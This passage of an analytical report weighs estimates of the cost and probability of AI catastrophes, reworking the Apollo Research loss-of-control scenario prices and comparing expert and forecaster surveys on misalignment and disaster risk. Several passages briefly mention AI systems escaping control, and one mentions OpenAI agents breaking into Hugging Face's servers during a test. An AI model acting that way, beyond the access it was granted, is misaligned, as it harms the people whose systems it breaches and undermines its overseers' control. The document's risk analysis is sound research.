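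The rule alone gives the same upper limit for losses above $100 billion, because none of those has occurred in the three years either. The Pareto law lowers that limit. If at most one event a year exceeds $1 billion, a loss above $100 billion would occur in at most 4 per cent of years at α = 0.7 and at most 0.1 per cent at α = 1.5, a fortyfold difference due entirely to the choice of exponent.

Smaller losses could help to settle that choice. Suppose AI agents cause ten losses a year above $1 million. A loss above $1 billion would then occur about once every 13 years if α is 0.7, but only once every 3,200 years if α is 1.5. Analysts could estimate an α of 0.7 to within about 0.1 from the costs of 50 such losses, without having to wait for a disaster. But they could not use these smaller losses to detect a runaway process that begins only above a certain size.

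## Expert estimates of the size and likelihood of an AI catastrophe

Records of small losses are little help in estimating the size or likelihood of a kind of disaster that has never happened. Researchers have instead estimated the cost of hypothetical scenarios and asked experts how likely a catastrophe is. The cost estimates and the expert surveys rarely use the same definition of catastrophe, so multiplying a cost from one study by a probability from another usually gives a meaningless figure.

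### Twelve scenarios and their prices

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, the Apollo Research report that recommends restricting what agents can do, also estimates the cost of some of the disasters those restrictions are meant to prevent. Stix and colleagues searched 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies for detailed explanations of how an AI system could bring about some outcome. They kept the 40 scenarios that fit at least one of four published definitions of loss of control. Only 12 of these described the outcome precisely enough for the researchers to estimate its cost.

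The cost figures for six of the 12 scenarios come from existing estimates for similar events, and the other six are the paper's own rough calculations. The main text gives the range as $30 billion to $550 trillion, but the least costly scenario in the appendix is $3 billion.

| Outcome | Basis of the price | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system robs financial institutions | The scenario's own words, "billions of dollars" | $3 billion | $2–5 billion |
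| An email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | Medical costs if another 1% of American adults had an anxiety disorder | $6.3 billion a year | None |
| AI systems cause blackouts while balancing the grid | Value of lost load | $2.26 trillion | $0.82–3.69 trillion |
| Military AI systems set off clashes between the United States and China | Forecasts of the trade lost in a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion | $1–10 trillion |
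| A security system locks staff out of hospitals, ports and other infrastructure | Hurricanes Sandy and Maria, scaled up to the whole United States | $13.3 trillion | $1.28–25.4 trillion |
| Terrorists release biological weapons with an AI system's help | COVID-19 | $14.4 trillion | $13.8–15 trillion |
| People have to shut down a web of automated production | The Great Depression | $16.7 trillion | None |
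| An AI system releases a highly lethal virus | Death rates near those of the Black Death, at $50,000 a life | $120 trillion | $100–140 trillion |
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | The world's wealth, and a value of $50,000 a life | $543.5 trillion | $487–600 trillion |

### Three of the prices reworked

In the blackout scenario, American utilities hand control of the grid to AI systems that cut customers off to balance supply and demand, and the cuts become longer and more frequent. Stix and colleagues assumed that 5 to 15 per cent of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union would go unmet for three months, at a value of lost load of $10,000 to $15,000 per megawatt-hour:

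low estimate = 82 million megawatt-hours × $10,000 = $0.82 trillion

high estimate = 246 million megawatt-hours × $15,000 = $3.69 trillion

The appendix mistakenly gives the low estimate as $0.82 billion. A larger problem is that the values are for outages of 8 to 16 hours. If utilities announced the cuts in advance, a factory could move its shifts and lose less per megawatt-hour, but cuts long enough to stop the water supply and payments would cost more. The most extreme variant of *Business Blackout*, the Lloyd's scenario of a power cut lasting weeks, works out at about $6,200 of direct loss and $28,000 of GDP at risk per megawatt-hour. Using those values would widen the range to between $0.5 trillion and $6.9 trillion.

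The $16.7 trillion scenario involves decades of economic hardship after the shutdown. World output fell by about 15 per cent between 1929 and 1932, and 15 per cent of today's $111.3 trillion is $16.7 trillion, but that is the shortfall for only one year, at the bottom of the slump. If output were 5 per cent lower in the first year, 10 per cent in the second and 15 per cent in the third, the three years would cost 30 per cent of a year's output, or $33 trillion. If output then stayed 15 per cent below the old level for two decades before recovering, that would cost another $334 trillion. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is extremely conservative.

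One estimate of the cost of human extinction averages two figures. The first is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion. The second, $600 trillion, comes from a 2004 calculation by the legal scholar Richard Posner that valued each life at $50,000. That implies 12 billion lives, although only about 8 billion people are alive. At $10 million per life, a value commonly used in the United States, 8 billion lives would come to $80,000 trillion.

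The average of $543.5 trillion is less than five years of world output, which seems far too little for the end of humanity. Neither method suits extinction, because wealth has value only to people who can use it, and the value of a statistical life applies to small risks, not to the death of everyone. The figure shows little more than that extinction would be worse than anything else in the table.

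### Weaknesses of the method

Hurricane Maria did $90 billion of damage in Puerto Rico in 2017, equal to 87 per cent of the island's GDP. Stix and colleagues applied that percentage to US GDP to get their upper figure of $25.4 trillion for the security system that locks out staff. This comparison can bring in costs that do not belong to the scenario, because a hurricane destroys houses, roads and power lines, which an AI system that cancels passwords would leave intact. The cost of the lockout would be mainly lost output, which depends on how long staff take to regain access.

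The COVID-19 figure estimates economic impact, while the $120 trillion estimate for the lethal virus includes only the value of 2 to 2.8 billion deaths and leaves out the collapse in production that would follow. The lethal virus therefore appears only eight times as costly as COVID-19.

Stix and colleagues wanted to compare the scenarios by severity, meaning how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. They converted each price into a score from 0 to 100:

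score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The robbery scores 64, the depression 90 and extinction 100. Each scenario's scores for the two qualities are identical because both come from the same price, so the second score adds no information. In the email scenario, the harm persists because people take years to notice what the assistant is doing to them, but it scores only 66 for persistence because treating anxiety costs little compared with a blackout.

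The researchers deliberately gave no probabilities. Four of the 12 scenarios end in extinction, but this doesn't mean extinction has a one-in-three chance of happening. The share reflects what people choose to write about, and the researchers point out that extinction is also unusually easy to put a monetary value on.

### A survey of 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) give probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. They recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

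The survey covered 24 risks. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 ratings. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

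These alternatives are far from equal. At $10 million a life, a million deaths would come to $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion financial threshold. At the $50,000 a life that Stix and colleagues used, they would come to $50 billion, half the threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not match. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that each year. As a result, the scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

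The experts gave estimates for two scenarios. In the first, "business as usual", companies and governments add no further safeguards against AI risks. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the experts' average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from each of the five risks with the highest average severity, and from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

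| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With safeguards, only five stayed above 10 per cent, including environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent), but none fell below 5 per cent. The experts thus expected ordinary safeguards to roughly halve the danger from the worst risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately described these safeguards only briefly, so one expert may have pictured a voluntary code and another a licensing law.

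A 10 per cent chance over five years is about 2 per cent a year, or one event every 48 years. Insurers commonly plan for a disaster that happens once in 200 years, so by their standards each of these 18 catastrophes would be fairly frequent.

### Separating autonomous AI from misuse

Only part of this danger comes from AI systems acting on their own. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to do harm. Power centralisation, inequality and competition between developers are problems of markets and politics, and could become severe even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

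The category closest to an AI agent under weak control is misalignment, estimated at about 17 per cent without further safeguards and 9 per cent with them. Part of the 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities also belongs there, because that category includes harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents, but the published averages do not show how much. An agent without conflicting goals can also cause a disaster through a simple error, such as a misplaced decimal point.

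Adding the percentages would be a mistake because the categories overlap. An AI system that helps to make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The risks may also share causes. For 18 risks with a 10 per cent chance each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent (1 − 0.9^18), but 10 per cent if the same event set off all of them. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for this combined probability.

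Popular accounts have blurred these distinctions. The University of Queensland (2026) announced that the experts saw at least a 10 per cent probability of catastrophic outcomes from AI. This is true but understates their estimates, because the chance of any catastrophe must be at least as high as that of the most likely one, 21.5 per cent. CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, reported 10 per cent odds for "rogue or weaponized" AI, but the study contains no such estimate. Saeri and colleagues used 10 per cent only as a reference line for comparing the risks.

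### Forecasts of smaller and larger events

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its regular panel of AI experts and successful forecasters in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, gave 70 per cent, and the general public 35 per cent. If such an event happens, experts see a one in four chance that it comes by 2031, which puts the overall chance of one by then at about 16 per cent.

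An event counts under this question if it meets either the death threshold or the financial one, so the crash of one crowded aircraft because of an AI error would qualify. At $10 million a life, 50 deaths come to $500 million, one two-hundredth of the financial threshold. The 62 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about losses of $100 billion. The answers about causes are more useful here. The forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often from deliberate human use of AI as a weapon.

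The institute also asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08 per cent if AI progress is slow and 1 per cent if it is rapid. For 2100, the figures were 2 and 10 per cent. Slow progress means AI remains a capable assistant, while rapid progress means it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

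These percentages are much lower than the 21.5 per cent from Saeri and colleagues, but they refer to 800 million deaths, which is 800 times the threshold of a million that Saeri and colleagues used. If deaths followed a Pareto law with an exponent of 0.7, as many cyber losses do, an event 800 times as large would be about 108 times rarer. That would reduce 21.5 per cent to 0.2 per cent, which lies between the institute's two figures. Nobody has shown that deaths from AI would follow this law, but if they did, the difference in definition alone could produce a gap this wide.

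The forecasting site Metaculus has asked a question closer to the subject of weak control, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. In January 2025, 135 forecasters gave a 75 per cent chance to a malfunction that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. For 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage, 36 forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance in December 2024. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the AI system must behave unexpectedly, so a disaster that a person ordered does not count. A disaster caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system, does not count either. The negligence rule could exclude many accidents under weak control, including one in which an agent runs unmonitored over a weekend.

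The institute's experts gave about a 16 per cent chance by 2031 to an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, while Metaculus forecasters gave a 25 per cent chance, over nearly the same period, to an accident with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. The definitions cannot explain this disagreement, because almost any accident of the larger size would also count as the smaller event, so the smaller event should be more likely. The two groups hold different views, and the Metaculus figures are also older and come from few people.

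One of the institute's questions was only about financial losses, specifically those from cybercrime reported to the FBI. These losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The difference of $24 billion a year comes from many separate crimes, mostly frauds by people who use AI to deceive their victims. At that rate, the additional losses would total $100 billion in just over four years without any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues asked about harm over five years, and their article does not limit a catastrophe to one event, so some of their experts may have been thinking of steady losses like these.

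The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence, concludes that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*. The review appeared before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. That attack does not refute the conclusion, because OpenAI could still stop the agents once it had found them.

### Who answers, and how their answers are combined

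Estimates of the risk can depend heavily on who is asked. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the danger debated it. The concerned group, all specialists in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The concerned group's estimate was more than 160 times as high.

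Saeri et al. invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them (20 per cent) took part. Other participants volunteered or joined through professional networks. Worried experts may be more willing to spend time on such a survey, which would raise its average estimate. For example, if 200 of 1,000 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and the other 800 put it at 2 per cent, the average for all 1,000 is 5.6 per cent. If 60 per cent of the worried experts reply but only 10 per cent of the others do, the response rate is also 20 per cent, but the average among respondents is 12.8 per cent.

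The researchers acknowledge this bias and add that experts who rate only their own subject may be especially worried about it. Two of the 272 panel members, Cristian Trout and Rajiv Dattani, have a commercial interest in AI insurance, but two people could hardly change the averages. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, but had no influence on the analysis.

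Group estimates also depend on how individual answers are averaged. Six members of the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) gave chances of 1, 2, 10, 16, 35 and 40 per cent for the AI item in a 2024 list of possible precursors of existential risk. The ordinary average is 17 per cent, but the group published 9.7 per cent, using a method that gives less weight to the highest answers. One member reported wavering between 0.2 and 20 per cent. Saeri and colleagues report ordinary averages, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians, which are little affected by a few very high answers.

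The institute corrected the wording of one result after critics objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel. It had appeared to report a 23 per cent probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had actually asked experts what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best. Without a probability for each speed of progress, nobody can combine the institute's slow and rapid forecasts into a single figure.

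### Forecasters' record on AI

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that most superforecasters earned the title by ranking in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency. The tournament's questions were mainly about geopolitics and had answers within about a year. They have been less successful at forecasting AI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

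*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 both groups expected AI to have a larger impact by 2040 than they had nine months earlier. If forecasters still underestimate the pace of progress, they may also underestimate the danger. But predicting what AI can do is different from predicting what damage it will cause, since a forecaster could be right about a system's mathematical ability and wrong about whether anyone would connect it to a power grid.

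There is almost no track record for judging forecasts of AI disasters. A forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 10 per cent chance is not proved wrong if it doesn't happen, since that was the more likely outcome. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 10 to 20 per cent, but Axios reports that he also called such numbers wild guesses. Prominent people's guesses range from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 per cent to the AI scientist Yann LeCun's "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Some of these guesses refer to extinction, while others include a collapse of civilisation.

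### The sceptical case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt both the danger and the value of quantifying it. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that companies would use an AI system for important tasks only after it had proved reliable in minor ones, which would give people many chances to discover that it was unsafe. They also think people could control a very capable system through ordinary engineering, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and circuit breakers.

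British financial firms have so far given their agents little autonomy, as this view predicts. But slow adoption protects people only from systems that must be adopted to do harm, not from agents that attack from outside. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, even though Hugging Face had never adopted them. Such agents can reach a cautious hospital as easily as a careless one, though the cautious hospital may be better defended.

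Saeri and colleagues question whether companies have enough reason to be careful. A developer that slows down to make its systems safer bears the whole cost, but other people get most of the benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where regulators or customers punish unsafe products, as they do in aviation. It is weaker for a developer's internal tests, which customers never see.

Stix and colleagues go further and argue that society is very unlikely to avoid a serious loss-of-control threat forever, because companies will have growing reasons to give AI systems wider access and even a system with the right goals can malfunction. Their conclusion depends on whether the danger persists. A constant 1 per cent chance each year gives a 63 per cent chance over a century. But if better safeguards halve the yearly chance every ten years, the total never exceeds about 18 per cent. In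 commercial aviation, for example, the accident rate fell while air travel grew.

Narayanan and Kapoor raised an objection to probabilities in a 2024 essay that is harder to answer. An insurer can calculate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but extinction caused by AI has no such record and no accepted theory from which to calculate the chance. A stated probability is therefore a personal judgement that looks like a measurement. They conclude that governments should not base policy on these numbers.

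A government still has to decide how much to spend on prevention, and any amount implies some view of the likelihood. The objection is also much stronger for extinction than for a loss of $100 billion, because blackouts, cyberattacks and market failures have left records. A forecaster can at least ask how an AI agent would change such events.

### From a 10 per cent chance to a sum of money

It is tempting to turn the survey into an expected loss, the average loss over many repetitions of the same five years:

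10% × $100 billion = $10 billion

If one risk had a 10 per cent chance of causing a financial loss above $100 billion, the expected loss would be at least $10 billion. This is a minimum because it counts every loss above the threshold as exactly $100 billion and leaves out all smaller losses. The category has no upper limit, so it would also include a loss of $5 trillion.

The true average depends on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If losses above $100 billion followed a Pareto law with an exponent of 1.5 and could not exceed $30 trillion, a year of American output, their average would be about $280 billion and the expected loss $28 billion. With an exponent of 0.7, the average would be about $1.1 trillion and the expected loss $108 billion. The survey provides no evidence for choosing one exponent over the other.

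The 10 per cent, however, covers every kind of catastrophe, including those that would kill a million people or end democracy without great financial loss. If only half of that probability involved financial losses above $100 billion, the floor would fall to $5 billion. The floors for 18 risks also cannot be added to make $180 billion, because one disaster could belong to several categories and its cost would be counted more than once.

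A survey could produce a better estimate by asking for the chance of several sizes of loss. Suppose experts gave 10 per cent to a loss above $100 billion, 3 per cent to one above $1 trillion and 0.5 per cent to one above $10 trillion:

| Size of loss | Chance | Lowest possible loss | Contribution to the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion to $1 trillion | 7% | $100 billion | $7 billion |
| $1 trillion to $10 trillion | 2.5% | $1 trillion | $25 billion |
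| Above $10 trillion | 0.5% | $10 trillion | $50 billion |

The floor would then be $82 billion instead of $10 billion. More than half of it would come from the 0.5 per cent chance, the estimate for which the experts would have the least evidence.
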